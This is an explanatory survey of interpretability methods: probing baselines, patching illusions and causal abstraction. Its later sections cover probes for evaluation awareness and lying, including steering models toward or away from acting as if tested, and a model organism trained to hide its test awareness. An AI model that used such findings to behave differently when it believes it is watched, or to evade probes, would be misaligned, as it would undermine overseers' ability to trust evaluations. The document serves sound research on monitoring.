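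A high R² alone doesn't show that Llama-2 has a detailed map, because a predictor that knows only which country a place is in, and always guesses that country's average location, gets an R² of 0.96 or more. Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a model might represent only "in France" or "in Japan", and the probe would learn where to put each country. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. The largest model's error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where chance is 0.5. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right location, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence for a real spatial representation.

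When Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out whole continents, every set of activations or word vectors did worse than guessing the average location. But Barenholtz also found evidence for the map that country membership can't explain. A new probe still ordered places within countries moderately well, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, after Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that a linear method could predict from the country.

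At the scale of a city, the evidence mostly disappears. Garg predicted locations from the spelling of each name, using only counts of two- to four-character sequences:

| Places | Spelling only (R²) | Llama-2-7B (R²) | Llama-2-70B (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

For the world, spelling leaves 0.39 of the variation unexplained, and the largest model accounts for 0.30 of the total, or 77% of what spelling leaves. For New York, where names often include a borough or a street number, the smaller model does worse than spelling, and the larger one differs from spelling by less than the margin of error. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested only that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of cities.

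A good part of the original claim therefore holds. Llama-2's activations contain much more information about where a place is than its name or input embeddings do, and the difference comes from the trained layers. Much of this information is about which country a place is in, with some about where it lies within that country. Probing cannot establish whether the model uses any of it, although Gurnee and Tegmark found that fixing the value of a single unit in Llama-2-7B changed the model's predicted decade for a song, film or book.

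### Choosing a baseline

Researchers can randomise different things, and each choice tests a different claim.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Do the activations have any relation to the property? |
| Fully random weights | Did training add anything to what the input and the network's design already provide? |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | Do the trained layers do better than random processing of the same embeddings? |
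| Early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) | Did the rest of training add anything? |

Shuffled labels are the easiest baseline to beat. Even the random versions of Pythia would beat it, since their R² of 0.38 is far above zero. Fully random weights are a suitable baseline for the claim that a model has learned geography. Information in Pythia's embeddings would then count as learned, because training produced the embeddings too. For the claim that a model builds up a map as it processes a name, the baseline has to include the embeddings. But random layers also damage the information that passes through them. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random layers' 0.38 while containing less accessible information than the embeddings, which have an R² of 0.45. The trained layer therefore needs to beat both.

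Early checkpoints are useful because language models tend to learn which words occur together before they learn more complicated patterns, according to research that Karkada and colleagues cite. If a probe does as well on an early checkpoint as on the final model, simple word associations may be enough to explain its result. The p-value formula doesn't apply here, since checkpoints from one training run are not independent random draws.

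None of these baselines rules out everything a probe could learn from the text. Spelling alone predicted the locations of the world's places better than Pythia's embeddings did. Barenholtz found a similar problem with a claim about emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The claim rested partly on stories that never name the emotion a character feels. Averages of ordinary word vectors over similar stories separated twelve emotions with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, because a story about grief uses other words associated with grief.

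Sometimes the best baseline is specific to the task. In Othello, a move can flip discs, so a network that tracks the game has to do more than remember who played where. Garg built a baseline that knew who had placed each disc but ignored flips, and it predicted the contents of squares with 80% accuracy. A linear probe on the Othello network that labelled squares "black", "white" or "empty" reached only 74%. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead, the probe reached 99% and the baseline 81%. The probe therefore gives very good evidence that the network keeps track of flips, but only with the second set of labels.

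Researchers need more than one random network, whichever kind they choose. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested models of electrical activity in the brain and compared pairs of random copies of the same model. Scores within a pair differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, so a trained model that beats a single random copy by 0.05 may do so only because that copy happened to score low.

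## Does the model use what a probe reads out?

A probe that beats an untrained baseline shows that training added information about a property, but this information may not affect the model's output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. They then trained probes to tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones.

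The probe scored 82.8% on one type of network and 82.9% on the same type trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, while guessing would give 50%. Memorising doesn't explain these scores, because the probe's training and test sentences had different main verbs. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which were pretrained on other text. When the networks started from random embeddings, the probe scored about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two versions of the task.

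An automatic procedure sorted the sentences by tense, but its labels matched the probe's only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. A second experiment avoided this problem. The networks' task was to determine whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c", which was irrelevant to the task, at a random place in half of the strings. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance. Networks with fewer units did the task equally well but retained less information about the "c", which suggests that networks keep irrelevant details when they have spare capacity.

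### Removing, swapping and adding

One way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove it from the activations. In the toy model from the first section, "the dogs" had the activation (2, 5, 1) and scored 2 along the number direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting the direction twice gives (0.8, 5, −0.6), which scores 0. "The dog" scored −1, so adding the direction once gives (1.6, 5, −1.2), which also scores 0. But a new probe could still separate the two phrases, because they now score 1 and 2 along the direction (0.8, 0, −0.6). Removal therefore has to continue until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common answer.

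In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed the directions a probe uses from BERT's final activations and measured how well the model could still predict words. For comparison, they also removed an equal number of random directions each time. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
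|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a phrase begins | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could find the beginnings of phrases quite well (guessing would give 59%), yet removing this information did not harm BERT's accuracy. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags did a lot of harm. When Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct tags back and retrained its last step, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the damage did come from losing the tags. They also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Removing that information left only 30 of 768 dimensions, random removal did nearly as much damage, and restoring the labels brought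 accuracy back to only 73.8%.

In these tests BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which makes the task mostly copying. When the word was hidden, removing information about the 12 tags lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing information about where phrases begin lowered it by less than one point. However, the method removes only what a linear probe can find, and editing the final activations cannot show whether earlier layers had already used the information.

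Patching swaps information between two inputs instead of deleting it. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activation of one component, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably helps the model recall where a landmark is. Researchers can also patch along a single direction v:

patched h_B = h_B + (s_A − s_B)v,

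where h_B is the activation for the second input and s_A and s_B are the two inputs' scores along v. Patching from "the dog" into "the dogs" changes the score from 2 to −1 and produces (0.2, 5, −1.4).

Steering adds a chosen multiple of a direction to the model's activations, without needing a second input. Because the researcher sets the multiple, steering can push activations far beyond any value the model would normally produce. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite cases in which a probe was accurate but steering along its direction didn't reliably change behaviour. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to separate correlations from the effects of interventions. If changing an activation makes a model refuse requests, for example, this shows that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that refusals normally arise this way.

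### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The Othello network mentioned earlier is the best-known case of a decoded property passing such a test. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small GPT model on 20 million games of random legal moves. A neural-network probe read the contents of the board's squares with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on a network with random weights.

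The researchers then picked one disc and adjusted the network's activation in small steps until the probe's output for that disc changed to the other colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also use activations from earlier moves and would otherwise partly restore the original board.

Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, because each move has to trap some of the opponent's discs. The researchers compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's most probable moves, and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. The network averaged 2.68 errors on this measure without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which is especially hard to explain by memorised sequences.

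Li and colleagues thought that the network represented the board nonlinearly, because linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) introduced the more successful labels mentioned earlier, "mine", "yours" and "empty", which take the viewpoint of the player about to move. Suppose a disc scores +1 along some direction when it belongs to that player and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then scores +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. To work out the disc's colour, a probe must combine the score with whose turn it is, which only a nonlinear probe can do.

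The new labels also made the edits much simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square at every layer left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction, which should erase a disc, left 0.02. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that seven other language models, including Llama-2 and Mistral, also learn the board's layout from lists of moves, so the finding is probably not specific to one small network.

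This evidence from Othello is about as strong as any available, partly because the game's rules determine exactly which moves should follow from each edit. Nobody can work out in such detail what a chatbot should do after an edit to its representation of, say, honesty.

Even here, the network's internal representation of the board doesn't fully explain how it finds legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right set of legal moves before the layer where the whole board could be decoded. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the board representation late in the game still changed the moves as expected, with only 0.112 errors, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding a legal move.

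### How much else does an intervention change?

An intervention is hard to interpret if it changes the target property only partly, or changes other properties too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes a score for each problem. Completeness measures how thoroughly an intervention changes its target, and selectivity measures how little it changes something else. For selectivity, a separate probe predicts the other property before and after the intervention:

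selectivity = 1 − d(p_after, p_before) / m,

where d is the amount of probability that moves from one answer to another, and m is the most that could have moved. For example, an edit aimed at grammatical number might also affect tense. If a tense probe gives "present" a probability of 90% before the edit and 60% afterwards, 0.3 has moved out of a possible 0.9, and selectivity is 0.67.

The overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. If the same edit, with its selectivity of 0.67, has a completeness of 1, its reliability is 2 × 1 × 0.67 / 1.67, or 0.8. Reliability is low if either score is low. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its completeness is 0, so its reliability is also 0.

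Interventions that score higher on completeness tend to score lower on selectivity. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that a more powerful intervention may be more complete but may also do more collateral damage, in which case a change in the output is weak evidence about the target property. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) compared the method it introduces with three older ones on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. The new method achieved perfect completeness and was more reliable than the older methods on all but one set of sentences, where one of the older methods was more selective.

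A perfect completeness score means only that a probe reads the new value from the activation, but the model's later layers may read that activation differently. A high selectivity score likewise covers only the side effects that someone trained a probe to detect.

### Can a patch create the effect it seems to find?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more surprising problem. A patch can change the output in exactly the expected way by opening a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

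h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The third unit copies x to the output. The first unit also contains x but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that weights the first two units equally, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would have given the same output. The two inputs differ along this direction only because of the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, but the patch also activates the dormant second unit, which raises the output.

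Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in a real language model by giving GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". Earlier research found that parts of layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that parts of later layers use this signal to pick the other name. Layer 8 also contains a block that expands the activation from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses it again, but this block had seemed to contribute almost nothing to the task.

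The researchers used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They trained one direction inside the block and another in the model's main activation after layer 8, then patched between sentences with the two names in opposite orders. The table gives the average reduction in GPT-2's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means GPT-2 came to prefer the wrong name on average.

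| What they patched | Inside the block | Main activation |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the main activation, all three patches work. In the block, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching everything makes GPT-2 slightly more confident in the correct name. At least 2,304 of the block's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output, so there are many possible disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

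### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions would also reject genuine representations. In the three-unit network, the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder alone, from input 5 into input 1, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The output rises by 0.8 instead of 4, an 80% smaller effect, so the third unit would count as an illusion under the test.

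This result depends on the length of the remainder. If we rescale the remainder to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, the patch gives the full 5. But the remainder of the supposedly illusory direction points the same way, so patching with it also gives 5. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output, and the evidence for an illusion has to come from GPT-2.

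Wu and colleagues point out that the patch inside the block made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they count as a failure to find anything. They also distrust log-odds, because a drop in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% cuts the log-odds by about 50%. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2 initially favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, and cutting the log-odds by 46.7% lowers this to roughly 6 to 1. The patch had a substantial effect, though usually not enough to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that this matters because several components often share one signal, so there may be no single component that can change the answer alone.

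Their other disagreement is about what to call the phenomenon. Wu and colleagues regard such effects as discoveries about how information is spread across a network. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every block between two communicating parts of a model represents whatever those parts communicate. If the claim is about what GPT-2 normally uses, Makelov and colleagues have the better argument. Patching the whole block, which gives it the values it would have had for the other sentence, doesn't move GPT-2 towards the other name.

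The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found the position of the names in the main activation after layer 8, where patching changed about 70% of the answers, and found hardly any sign of it in the block. This is a good reason to patch the whole component as well as the direction, and to be suspicious if only patching the direction works.

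### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, which is a stronger claim than that it uses one property. For the sentences about Mary and John, the algorithm might first determine whether the repeated name came first and then output the other name. Researchers look for a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's intermediate steps. They swap the value of a step between two inputs, translate the result back into activations, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

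Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. Their proof needs fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output has an activation that produces it. These assumptions are enough because the map can do the computing itself, much as a large probe can do the tagging. The activation identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute each step of the algorithm from it and then select an activation that produces the required output.

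The problem also shows up in experiments. With flexible maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with the two names. The smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task, also matched the algorithm. In another task, comparing pairs of objects, linear maps fitted the first layer more easily than later ones, but this difference vanished with more powerful maps.

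If the maps must be linear, the proof no longer applies and the differences between layers return. But the result then depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and some networks don't always do so. The restriction can also hide a real match if the researcher chooses the wrong variables. Someone who used a linear method to look for "black" and "white" in the Othello network could have concluded that it didn't represent the board. Linearity doesn't guarantee that a finding is genuine either, since the suspicious directions in GPT-2 were also linear.

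Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. One of their results suggests a partial solution. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. Reporting how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map would therefore be more informative than a single score, just as description length is more informative than a probe's final accuracy.

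### Two routes to the same output

The difficulty of tracing a mechanism remains even when the interventions are perfectly clean. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output Y is 1 if either of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B.

If a researcher removes A by setting it to 0, B still carries the input, so the output is correct. The same happens if they remove B. They would conclude from the first test alone that the network doesn't use A, and from the second alone that it doesn't use B.

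A common way to test an explanation of a network is to keep only the units it mentions, set the rest to 0, and check that the network still works. Suppose a network uses two units, A and B, but either is enough on its own. The explanations "only A", "only B" and "both A and B" then all pass. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because it rules out the correct one, "both A and B", and leaves a tie between the other two.

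Setting a unit to 1 when the input is 0 does separate them:

| | Y when X = 0 | Y after setting A to 1 | Y after setting B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted if only A matters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted if only B matters | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted if both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This is a patch, because A would have been 1 if the input had been 1. It works in only one direction. If the input is 1 and the researcher sets A to 0, B keeps the output the same.

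Removing A and B together would also reveal the redundancy, since the network fails whenever the input is 1. Testing every combination is easy with two units, but a language model has far too many components. Redundant routes may also operate only in some contexts, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate them. Studies of language models have found later components that become active only when an earlier one is removed.

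If removing the direction for a property doesn't change a model's behavior, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property. Suppose a developer removes a direction for "this is a test" and the model behaves as before. Its behavior may not depend on whether it is being tested, or it may still detect the test in another way.

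## How much does the answer depend on the wording of the test prompts?

Before a developer can remove a direction for "this is a test", someone has to find one. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than with real users. Asking the model is awkward because the question itself suggests a test, so several groups have looked for this recognition in the model's activations instead.

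### Subtracting one average from another

The usual method needs two sets of prompts, one that suggests a test and one that suggests ordinary use, or deployment. Researchers run the model on both, average the activations in each set and subtract:

v = (average on test-like prompts) − (average on deployment-like prompts).

The result is a direction for scoring new prompts.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, introduced this approach for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta. Their preferred probe came from 203 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" They ran each question once with each answer filled in, and subtracted the average activation at one answer from the average at the other to get the probe's direction. They balanced how often the letters A and B labelled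 each answer, so that the direction would not just encode a letter.

Nguyen and colleagues then used the probe to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had found meaningful features of evaluation awareness. The probe also classed most prompts from three of four deception tests as test-like, including every prompt in a test about insider trading.

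The comparison with random directions somewhat favoured the real probe, because the researchers used the same 400 prompts to pick the best of 80 layers for it but tried the random directions only at that layer. They also noticed that prompts classed as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that the probe mistook some real users' maths questions for tests.

### A test, or the layout of a test?

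Benchmark questions are often short problems with four lettered options, a format people rarely use when writing to a chatbot. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 4 for multiple-choice prompts and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the model represents the prompt as a test and 0 otherwise. Benchmark questions give (4, 1) and chat messages give (0, 0), so subtracting the chat activation from the benchmark activation gives the direction (4, 1). Each prompt's score is the dot product of its activation with this direction. A chat message rewritten as a multiple-choice question, (4, 0), scores 16, almost as high as a benchmark question, which scores 17. A casually worded test, (0, 1), scores only 1.

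Including all four kinds of prompt fixes this. The test prompts now average (2, 1, 0) and the deployment prompts average (2, 0, 0), so subtracting the second from the first cancels the layout and leaves the direction (0, 1, 0).

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried both versions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using trained linear probes instead of subtraction. The questions came from three popular benchmarks, and the chat messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. The two sets were matched in length. Another language model rewrote chat messages as benchmark questions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classed as evaluation.

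| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmark questions and chat messages | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Casually worded tests | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Chat messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The first probe was detecting layout. Tone had no effect, since chat messages rewritten in formal academic prose still scored about 0%. But the second probe read the same activations, so they must have contained something else that distinguished the groups. The experiment therefore shows that the first probe does not detect tests, but it somewhat supports the claim that the model represents the difference.

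The support is weaker than the second column suggests. The "casually worded tests" were opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations, and an opening line may contain no sign of a test. Devbunova also checked the second probe on new prompts from the same sources it was trained on, so it could have succeeded by recognising the sources. When given 920 harmful requests from two safety-testing datasets, the probe classed them all as deployment.

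There is a further difficulty, which affects the first column too. The labels record where a prompt came from, not what the model took it for. A chat message with four lettered options does look like a test, and if the model mistook it for one, the first probe read the model correctly. Format may be a large part of how models recognise tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether prompts were tests and why. In models under 5 billion parameters, layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given. Near 12 billion parameters the figure was about 60%, and another 35% or so involved working out the purpose of the prompt or remembering a benchmark. (A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones.)

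### Do larger models know more about being tested?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Scores rose with model size, and the researchers proposed using this trend to forecast the behaviour of future models. They left out the Qwen family, whose results did not fit the trend and which they suspected had been trained on benchmark data.

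Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same kind of probe on 11 models and found no such trend. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and then partly recovered as model size increased. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the highest score, 0.873, but did no better than guessing when Manek asked it directly to classify the same prompts.

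*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) offers an explanation for such disagreements. Noël wrote six introductions telling the model that it was in a test and six telling it that it was in ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text was identical within each pair, so its topic and layout could not affect the direction. Noël then scored four Qwen2.5 models on the 400 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues had used.

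Three of the pairs share a test introduction, which describes a trial that human supervisors are watching, and differ only in the deployment introduction. The scores below show how far the best layer's AUROC is from 0.5.

| Deployment introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
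| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they happened to choose the first row, and that it shrinks if they chose the last. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one, and both published correlations fall within the range of these 36 results.

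Four models are very few for a correlation, so this could be noise. But when Noël split the scoring prompts into random halves, the 36 slopes from one half correlated at 0.78 with those from the other, so the slope depends much more on the introductions than on which prompts were scored. Two other model families also gave correlations of both signs.

### How the variation divides

Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in Noël's scores. Much of the rest came from particular models responding differently to particular introductions. In the table, the 7B model beats the 0.5B model in the first row and loses to it in the last. Noël summarises how well a design can compare models with a coefficient from educational and psychological testing:

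Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/kn).

Here σ²ₘ is the variance due to real differences between models, σ²ₘw is the variance from models responding differently to different introductions, σ²ₘᵢ is the variance from models responding differently to different scored prompts, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. The study uses k pairs of introductions and n blocks of scored prompts. A coefficient of 1 would mean that differences between the models' scores came entirely from real differences between the models, and 0.80 is a conventional standard.

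With one pair of introductions and one block of prompts, the coefficient was 0.018. Adding more scored prompts would raise it to at most 0.021, because this shrinks only the terms divided by the number of prompts. Adding more pairs of introductions would raise it to at most 0.541. If the models really differed as much as published scores suggest, about nine pairs would reach the standard of 0.80, but current practice uses one. These exact values come from four models and do not carry over to other families, where the coefficient for a single pair was as high as 0.263, still far below the standard.

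Wording also matters when researchers ask models outright. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that using one fixed set of questions for every model family can lower AUROC by up to 0.08.

Noël also found that a classifier could sort the 400 scoring prompts into testing and deployment with an AUROC of 0.993, using only which words each prompt contained and no language model. The testing prompts are mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real requests. The baselines Nguyen and colleagues used, length and special characters, were therefore much too weak. The word classifier did have an advantage over the probe, because it was trained on the labels of these prompts and the probe was not.

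A fairer control repeats the probe's whole procedure with scrambled labels. Noël took the questions Manek had used and randomly chose, for each one, which answer counted as test-like. The resulting directions contain no information about testing, but on four Qwen models they still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, measured as distance from 0.5. Chaudhary and colleagues' trend held up better, though against a milder correction. Correcting for the choice of the best layer lowered the trend's correlation with model size from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël could not run the stricter control on their models.

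Models may still represent being tested, and Noël doesn't claim otherwise. On average, 27% of the variance in the 36 directions was common to all of them. That shared part could represent being tested, or something else the test introductions have in common, such as being watched.

### What matched pairs add

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) reported a more favourable result the same month in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair contain the same task but have different framings, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction separated prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real chat messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, and random directions did not match this.

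Steering along the direction also affected what models wrote. Another language model rated how clearly each answer showed awareness of a test, on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in one model and 0.2 in another. Without steering, however, a prompt's score along the direction poorly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for random directions.

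The matched pairs prevent the task's topic and layout from influencing the direction, but these can still affect the evaluation, because MASK prompts and chat messages differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a direction built from matched pairs is unlikely to depend on such features. Their argument is reasonable, but Noël's directions came from even more closely matched prompts and still varied greatly with the wording.

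The two studies are compatible because they address different claims. Heidari and colleagues have evidence that each of six models contains at least one direction related to testing that can influence its output. Noël's results undermine the claim that one model is more aware of tests than another, which would need much more evidence.

### Checking against what the model recognised

All these studies lack a record of which prompts the model believed were tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created one by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. When the instructions stated that this was not an evaluation, the figure dropped to 0.1%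 even though the questions had the same layout, so the sign doesn't just track format.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign before it appeared, using four directions found by contrasting prompts, including one from the same 16 pairs. Each direction's median AUROC across four sets of prompts was between 0.45 and 0.56, about the same as guessing. The direction from the 16 pairs scored 0.931 on one set, but on that set the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

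Steering with that same direction worked much better. On harmful requests from a safety benchmark, steering towards evaluation raised the rate of section signs from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can therefore influence whether a model acts as if it is in a test without showing whether the model represents a given prompt as a test.

This is the most direct test of the probes so far, but it covers only one model, and the researchers built the directions on the original version and applied them to the retrained one. The sign also mostly follows the cues of exam questions. It rarely appeared on safety tests, even though the original model sometimes remarked on those tests.

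### Other directions found by contrast

Subtracting averages removes what the two sets of prompts have in common and keeps their differences. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing among the things that often differ by accident. Researchers use the same subtraction to find directions for refusal and truthfulness, including those used in some lie-detection probes. Noël also ran the random-swap control on refusal. Across both concepts, the real direction clearly beat the control in only 3 of 11 cases.

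Collecting more examples doesn't help if they all use the same wording, because different wording might give a different direction. In Noël's experiment, a single task gave almost the same direction as the full set, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Changing the introductions lowered the similarity to 0.37.

The better approach is to vary the wording in both sets of contrasted prompts, report the score for each version, and include prompts where the concept appears without its usual format or the format appears without the concept, as Devbunova did. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar check for models' answers, counting a difference between evaluation and deployment framings only if it is larger than the difference ordinary paraphrasing makes.

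## Can activations show that a model is lying?

Researchers also use probes to look for lying. Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors, defines an AI as lying if it states something it believes to be false, a definition taken from the philosopher Don Fallis. A probe that separates lies from honest answers could be detecting any of several things that can also occur without a lie.

| What the probe detects | Example without a lie |
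|---|---|
| Falsehood | A model makes an honest mistake |
| The model's disbelief | A model plays a flat-earther because a user asked it to |
| Intent to deceive | A model misleads someone with a true statement |
| Talk about deception | A model summarises a spy novel |

### Classifying true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that a language model must track whether a sentence is true to continue it well. For example, text that begins "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and a false version with 34. They trained a small neural network on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth.

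On OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy at the best of five layers, ranging from 61% for animals to 81% for cities. On Llama-2-7b it averaged 83%. The same classifier averaged only 54% on activations from BERT, so it probably wasn't relying on wording that any language model would pick up.

Despite the paper's title, the labels recorded whether each statement was true, not whether the model believed it. A statement about where a company has its headquarters would still have a true or false label even if OPT had never learned the location.

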